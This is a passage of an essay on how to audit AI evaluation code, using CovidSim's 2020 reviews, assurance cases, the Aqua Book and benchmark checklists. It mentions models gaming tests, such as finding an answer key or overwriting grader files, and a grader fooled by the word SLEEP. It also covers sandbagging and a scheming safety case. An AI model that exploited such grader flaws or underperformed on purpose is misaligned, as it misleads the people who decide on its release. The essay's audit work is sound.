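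A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare described it in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) as part of what amounts to a licensing system. Early access lets officials run their own tests, which is a useful independent check, but it doesn't by itself let them look for mistakes in the developer's tests. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers evaluation code.

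In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. Evaluators inside a company would be well placed to read its evaluation code, but they would need a legal right to do so. Amodei also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Eglen issued his certificate 74 days after Report 9, so such a wait could leave time for a similar check.

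## Audit: what an examiner of AI evaluation code would have to check

An examiner with enough time and access also needs to know what to check and how to report it. In an audit, people independent of the authors check the work against stated criteria and report what they find. Of the 2020 reviews of CovidSim, only Eglen's certificate fits that description, and it covered just whether someone else could rerun the program and get the same numbers.

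Denim's review had no agreed scope, so complaints about layout appeared next to demands to close down a field of research. Nobody had set criteria in advance for how far two runs of CovidSim could acceptably differ, so Denim could treat a gap of 80,000 deaths on day 80 as a disaster while the developers treated it as ordinary randomness. Denim also had no access to the original code and no duty to report what was sound.

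More careful reviewers also chose their own questions. Rice and colleagues mentioned the missing university closures but did not investigate them further, since they had not set out to audit Report 9. An auditor would have had to find out whether Imperial used the same input file in March and how much the omission changed the projected deaths.

### A written argument from evidence to policy

In May 2020 a group of safety engineers and medical researchers proposed that any model guiding COVID-19 policy should come with an assurance case, a structured argument that links evidence to a claim and sets out the assumptions behind each link (Habli, Sujan and colleagues, 2020, *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models*). Such cases are compulsory in the British defence, nuclear and rail industries.

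They used Report 9 as their example and divided the case into three arguments. A scientific argument explains how far the simulation results support the scientists' advice. A policy argument explains how far that advice supports the chosen policy, given its costs and the country's values. A confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting the simulation, including its tests, its inputs and the suitability of an influenza program for a new virus. Scientists would be accountable for their results, and ministers for how they weighed those results.

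Habli and colleagues found some policy claims in Report 9 but no policy argument. They quoted Ferguson's remark that the code was "all in my head, completely undocumented". They wrote that in a safety-critical industry this would significantly undermine confidence in the results, but accepted that the Imperial team had worked under great time pressure.

Their most useful example is an input to Report 9, the assumption that 30% of hospital patients with COVID-19 would need critical care. This was a significant overestimate, partly because "critical care" in many other countries includes gentler breathing support than the invasive ventilation Imperial had in mind. If the true share were 15%, peak demand under the best mitigation would fall from eight times surge capacity to about four, which would still overwhelm hospitals.

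The case for closing schools is less secure. Without closures, suppression needed at least 9,700 beds. Half of that is 4,850, just under the surge capacity of about 5,000. However, the simulated measures started when intensive care cases reached a trigger, so fewer such cases would have delayed the measures and allowed more infections. Finding the net effect would have required rerunning the model. An assurance case would have shown which conclusions depended on the 30%, and therefore which ones justified a rerun.

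### CovidSim against an engineering standard

An assurance case needs good records. *Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling* (Horner and Symons, 2020) compares the public CovidSim archive with ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, an international software development standard. The standard divides a project into specification, logical design, physical design, programming, testing and maintenance, and calls for documents from each phase. The paper argues that a program with as much influence over policy as CovidSim should meet standards as high as those for software that controls cars and aircraft.

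Horner and Symons found no specification (a statement of what the program should do), design documents, test plan, test report or maintenance manual in the CovidSim archive. It contained test files but no explanation of their role. The code had about 11,000 statements in some 30 files, with half of the statements in a single file. About half of the code was extremely complex, mostly because conditions were nested inside other conditions.

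The missing specification matters most to an auditor, because a defect is a departure from what the authors intended. Horner and Symons describe a program at a European research institute that had once been control software for a nuclear reactor and still looked like it. By 1995 the institute used it only to test compilers, which nobody could have learned from the code. With a specification, Denim could have looked up whether the Imperial team meant CovidSim to skip hotels in its calculation of R0.

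Horner and Symons saw only public files, so Imperial may have had documents it didn't publish. They did not assess the epidemiology, and a program can give the right answers without any of these documents. Full compliance would also have taken a lot of work. By their rule of thumb, a detailed design takes about ten pages for each page of code, or some 2,200 pages for CovidSim.

Horner and Symons's first recommendation, which takes much less work, is that funders and journals require a baseline, a frozen copy of the code behind a published result. Imperial's website appeared to match code archives to papers, but the archives had later modification dates than the papers, so Horner and Symons couldn't tell which code had produced which result.

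### The Aqua Book

The British government already had guidance on checking its own models. In 2012, errors in models contributed to the collapse of a competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance* followed in 2013, and a working group then wrote the Aqua Book, published in 2015. The current edition is *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025).

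It defines four roles. A commissioner asks for the analysis, an analyst does it, an assurer checks it, and an approver confirms that the checks were adequate. One person can hold several roles in a small project, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people. The assurer considers whether the analysis meets its specification (verification) and whether it suits its purpose (validation). The amount of checking should grow with the complexity of the work and the harm an error could do. Anyone who reuses an old model may need to confirm that its methods and data still fit, which is relevant to CovidSim because it was adapted from an influenza program.

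In an AI company, the evaluation team would be the analyst, and the executives who decide on a release would be the commissioner. Separating the roles would prevent the people who wrote a grader from being the only ones to check it.

Departments did not always follow the guidance. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) drew on 12 case studies in four departments. A second analyst sometimes reviewed a model before use, but usually worked in the same team as the first. In one department's accounts, the National Audit Office found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models that nobody had independently verified. The department corrected both before publishing the accounts. Official guidance had called for an independent check, but the errors remained until an outside auditor found them. This lesson about independence applies to evaluation code as well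 as financial models.

### An audit of one evaluation, step by step

OpenAI's test of tacit biological knowledge can illustrate an audit of evaluation code. GPT-6 Astra exceeded the test's 80% threshold with 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. OpenAI counted the refusals as successes.

**The claim and the version.** The auditor writes down what the result is meant to show, in this case that Astra exceeds the threshold once refusals count as successes. The developer freezes a copy of everything that produced the result: the questions, answer key, harness, grader, settings and model checkpoint. Comparing these files with the published description would catch a wrong configuration, like the one behind Astra's first HealthBench results, or a missing input, like Report 9's university closures. It would not catch a mistake that appears in both.

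The auditor first reruns the grader on the 60 saved replies, which should give exactly 54 successes, and then puts the questions to the same checkpoint again. These reruns would catch missing files, unrecorded settings, miscopied figures and an unusually lucky run. They would not catch errors that recur on every run, such as an incorrect entry in the answer key.

The auditor tests the grader on attempts whose correct mark is already known. These attempts should include right and wrong answers, a right answer in unusual wording, a reply that lists every option, and an empty reply.

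The empty reply is worth including because it exposed a serious fault in τ-bench, which tests whether AI agents can handle customer service. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the grader passes an agent that leaves the booking alone. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried an agent that did nothing. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%.

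OpenAI's rule about refusals needs the same check. If the software counted empty replies as refusals, a model that returned nothing would get an adjusted score of 100%.

The auditor also needs enough known attempts of each kind. If a grader marks a share e of one kind wrongly, the chance that it marks n test attempts of that kind all correctly is (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 5% error rate, ten attempts would reveal no mistake 60% of the time, and the auditor would need 59 of each kind to bring that chance below 5%. The test would still miss faults that appear only with a kind of attempt nobody thought to include. It would also miss errors in the answer key unless a specialist works out some of the answers independently.

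**The auditor should read a random sample of transcripts from both successes and failures.** A transcript is the full record of what the model did during an attempt. Reading it can reveal a tool that stopped working, a refusal marked as a wrong answer, or a model that found the answer key, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp.

With only 60 replies, the auditor can read them all, but an auditor who reads only a sample of a larger test could miss rare problems. If a model cheats in 2% of its attempts, a random sample of 50 transcripts will include no cheating 36% of the time. Reading transcripts also wouldn't reveal that a model recognised the test if the model didn't mention it.

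An AI auditor can read every transcript. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve on published scientific results, uses an auditing agent to look for attempts to game the scoring. The paper also compares the agent's judgements with human judgements, which is necessary because an AI auditor is another grader that could be wrong.

**The auditor should recompute the statistics independently** by writing a new program from the description of the method and running it on the results for each task. This is more reliable than reading the developer's code, where outsiders apparently overlooked METR's mistaken penalty. Anyone who had fitted the curves as METR intended would have got different time horizons and could have asked why. Recomputing would not reveal grading errors or an unsuitable method, since both programs would use the same marks and the same method.

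**Vary the analysis choices.** The auditor should find out how much the result depends on choices that are neither right nor wrong, as the sensitivity analysis of CovidSim did for its inputs. Counting Astra's refusals as failures puts its score below the threshold, but leaving them out gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above it. This step would catch a conclusion that depends on one debatable choice, but not a fault common to all the versions, such as questions that don't measure laboratory skill.

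The auditor records how the claim changes when each error is corrected separately and then when all of them are corrected together. This step would catch a conclusion that holds after each individual correction but fails after all of them combined. It would miss any error that the earlier steps missed, and its result has little bearing on the release if the developer based that decision on something else.

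The report should also list what the auditor found sound and what nobody checked. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. They would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the verdict. This step would have helped Denim's review, because the developers could have explained that issue 116 did not involve identical inputs.

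### Checklists for tests and for reports

Published checks of AI evaluations cover parts of this procedure. Zhu and colleagues come closest to testing the code itself. They use their Agentic Benchmark Checklist to check whether a model can complete a task only if it has the ability in question, whether the grader's result matches real success, and whether the authors report the test's weaknesses. They applied it to ten popular tests of AI agents and found flaws in the tasks of seven, flaws in the grading of seven, and gaps in the reporting of all ten.

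| Test | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents could overwrite the files that graded them | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The grader varied the numbers in its test inputs but not their shape or layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | The grader accepted answers padded with irrelevant text, and some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
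| OSWorld, browser tasks | Real websites had changed since the authors wrote the test | 28 points too low for one agent |

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, the web-attack test that OpenAI later used for GPT-5.4 Thinking. One kind of attack makes a database pause by sending it a SLEEP command. The grader looked for the word SLEEP in the database's log without checking that the command had run, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its query. This inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. The researchers found another fault because agents passed one type of attack suspiciously easily in trial runs. Fixing it lowered success rates by 10%.

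These results are strong evidence that known attempts and trial runs find serious errors. But the ten tests were all public, and no one can assume that a developer's private tests have the same error rate. The checklist also doesn't connect a fault to a release decision. *Automating ML for Science* applies the checklist to its own test and names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the main gap. This is useful, but it isn't an independent review.

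STREAM is a checklist for what developers publish about their evaluations. Its criteria include whether a report identifies the exact model version, gives the number of runs and states whether anyone compared an automated grader with human graders. An auditor would need all of this to begin. Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report met no more than 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report no more than 5 of 19.

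None of the three stated concretely what results would have changed the company's conclusion, so an auditor can't tell which corrections would matter and can't complete the last step. The Gemini report also compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, which makes the results look considerably more worrying.

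The reports came out before STREAM, and three reports from one season can't represent current practice. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately before agreeing on a verdict, but they acknowledged that others might reasonably disagree. A report could meet every criterion and still contain results from a faulty grader, since STREAM covers the description of a test and not its code.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

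A safety case is an assurance case for the claim that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to the company, a model would need both basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause such harm, and tests showed that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

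*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines this argument. Six reviewers spent about one day a week on it for three months. They first read the safety case separately to avoid influencing one another, then looked for ways the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence and built three arguments against DeepMind's conclusion.

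The reviewers had trouble with the first step of an audit, establishing exactly what was being claimed. They couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in its decision to deploy the model or had meant it only as research. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. It also left unclear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory.

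Barrett and colleagues then challenged the idea that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses that the reviewers put at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. This shows that ordinary oversight can let through a single change that does enormous damage, even when nobody is trying to hide it, which weakens the company's argument. But because the crash was an accident, it doesn't show how easily someone could get away with deliberate sabotage.

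The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on those tests. They found only weak support for the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use, partly because the company had not ruled out deliberate underperformance.

However, the steps the reviewers describe do not include rerunning the tests or checking the graders, although Google DeepMind had published the tests. If a grader had marked some of Gemini's successful attempts as failures, the model would have looked safer than it was, and this review would probably have missed the error. The CovidSim review had the opposite problem in 2020. Critics read the code closely but paid much less attention to the argument that connected the code to a policy.

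### Auditors inside the company

An internal audit team could examine both the argument and the code. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes teams that report directly to a company's board, as internal auditors do in banks and most large listed companies. The team could include employees, outside contractors or both, and could have access to evaluation results, logs and code.

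Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them and of the company's governance. Checking whether an evaluation is valid is part of a model audit, which they rate as the most expensive kind and the most disruptive to releases. Its findings also go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheap and their findings stay current for longer, so a company might be tempted to do mainly those. An auditor could then confirm that a safety committee met and approved a score without anyone checking how the grader produced it.

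Employees can see confidential material with less risk of leaks than outsiders, but they depend on the company for their jobs. Reporting to the board protects them from the managers whose work they check, though less so if the board also wants the release to go ahead. An internal team is therefore better suited to the role of the Aqua Book's assurer than to that of an outside auditor.

### Is there time before a release?

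The obvious objection is that AI developers work too fast for this kind of audit. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about three months, and it covered only one round of criticism, with no reply. An audit that can start only when a model is finished will either delay the release or come too late to affect it.

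The review took three months partly because the reviewers worked part-time. Six people each worked one day a week, for a total of about 78 working days, which they could in theory complete in under three weeks if they worked full-time. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a faster review is possible, and some delays, such as waiting for a company to answer questions, don't get shorter when people work longer hours.

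Much of the evaluation code exists before the model does, because developers reuse many tests from one model to the next. An auditor can check a harness or a grader with an older model or with no model at all.

| Step | Before the model exists | Once it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Version and claim | Agree the threshold and the rules for refusals | Record the checkpoint and final settings |
| Rerun | Repeat the test with an older model | Regrade the saved replies and repeat some attempts |
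| Grader | Try attempts with known marks | Add any new kinds of attempt the model makes |
| Transcripts | Read those of an older model | Read those of the new model |
| Statistics | Analyse invented results with a known answer | Analyse the real results |
| Analysis choices | List the reasonable alternatives | Calculate the score under each |
| Effect on the claim | Work out which scores would be too close to the threshold | Correct the errors and report the verdict |

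Checking early can reveal errors that a check with current models would miss. METR's penalty became a noticeable problem only with the strongest models. An auditor could have invented results for a much stronger model with a true time horizon of, say, 30 hours, and checked whether the code returned 30. The code would have returned a higher number, and METR could have fixed the problem before any real model was strong enough for it to matter.

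Some checks have to wait for the new model, because a more capable model may find a way to cheat that its predecessors missed, refuse different questions or recognise more tests. Developers also often adjust the harness and grading in the last days before a launch, which can invalidate an earlier audit's findings. A finding should lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. Developers can reduce the risk from late changes by rerunning the known attempts at cheating after each one, much as the Imperial team ran regression tests. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend thorough periodic checks of the parts of a company that change slowly, and extra reviews when it releases a model.

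If time still runs out, the Government Analysis Function advises analysts to deal with the greatest risks first and disclose where the checking was insufficient. An AI developer could disclose those gaps in its system card. If nobody outside the evaluation team had read the transcripts, for example, the people deciding whether to release the model would know to leave a wider margin below the threshold.
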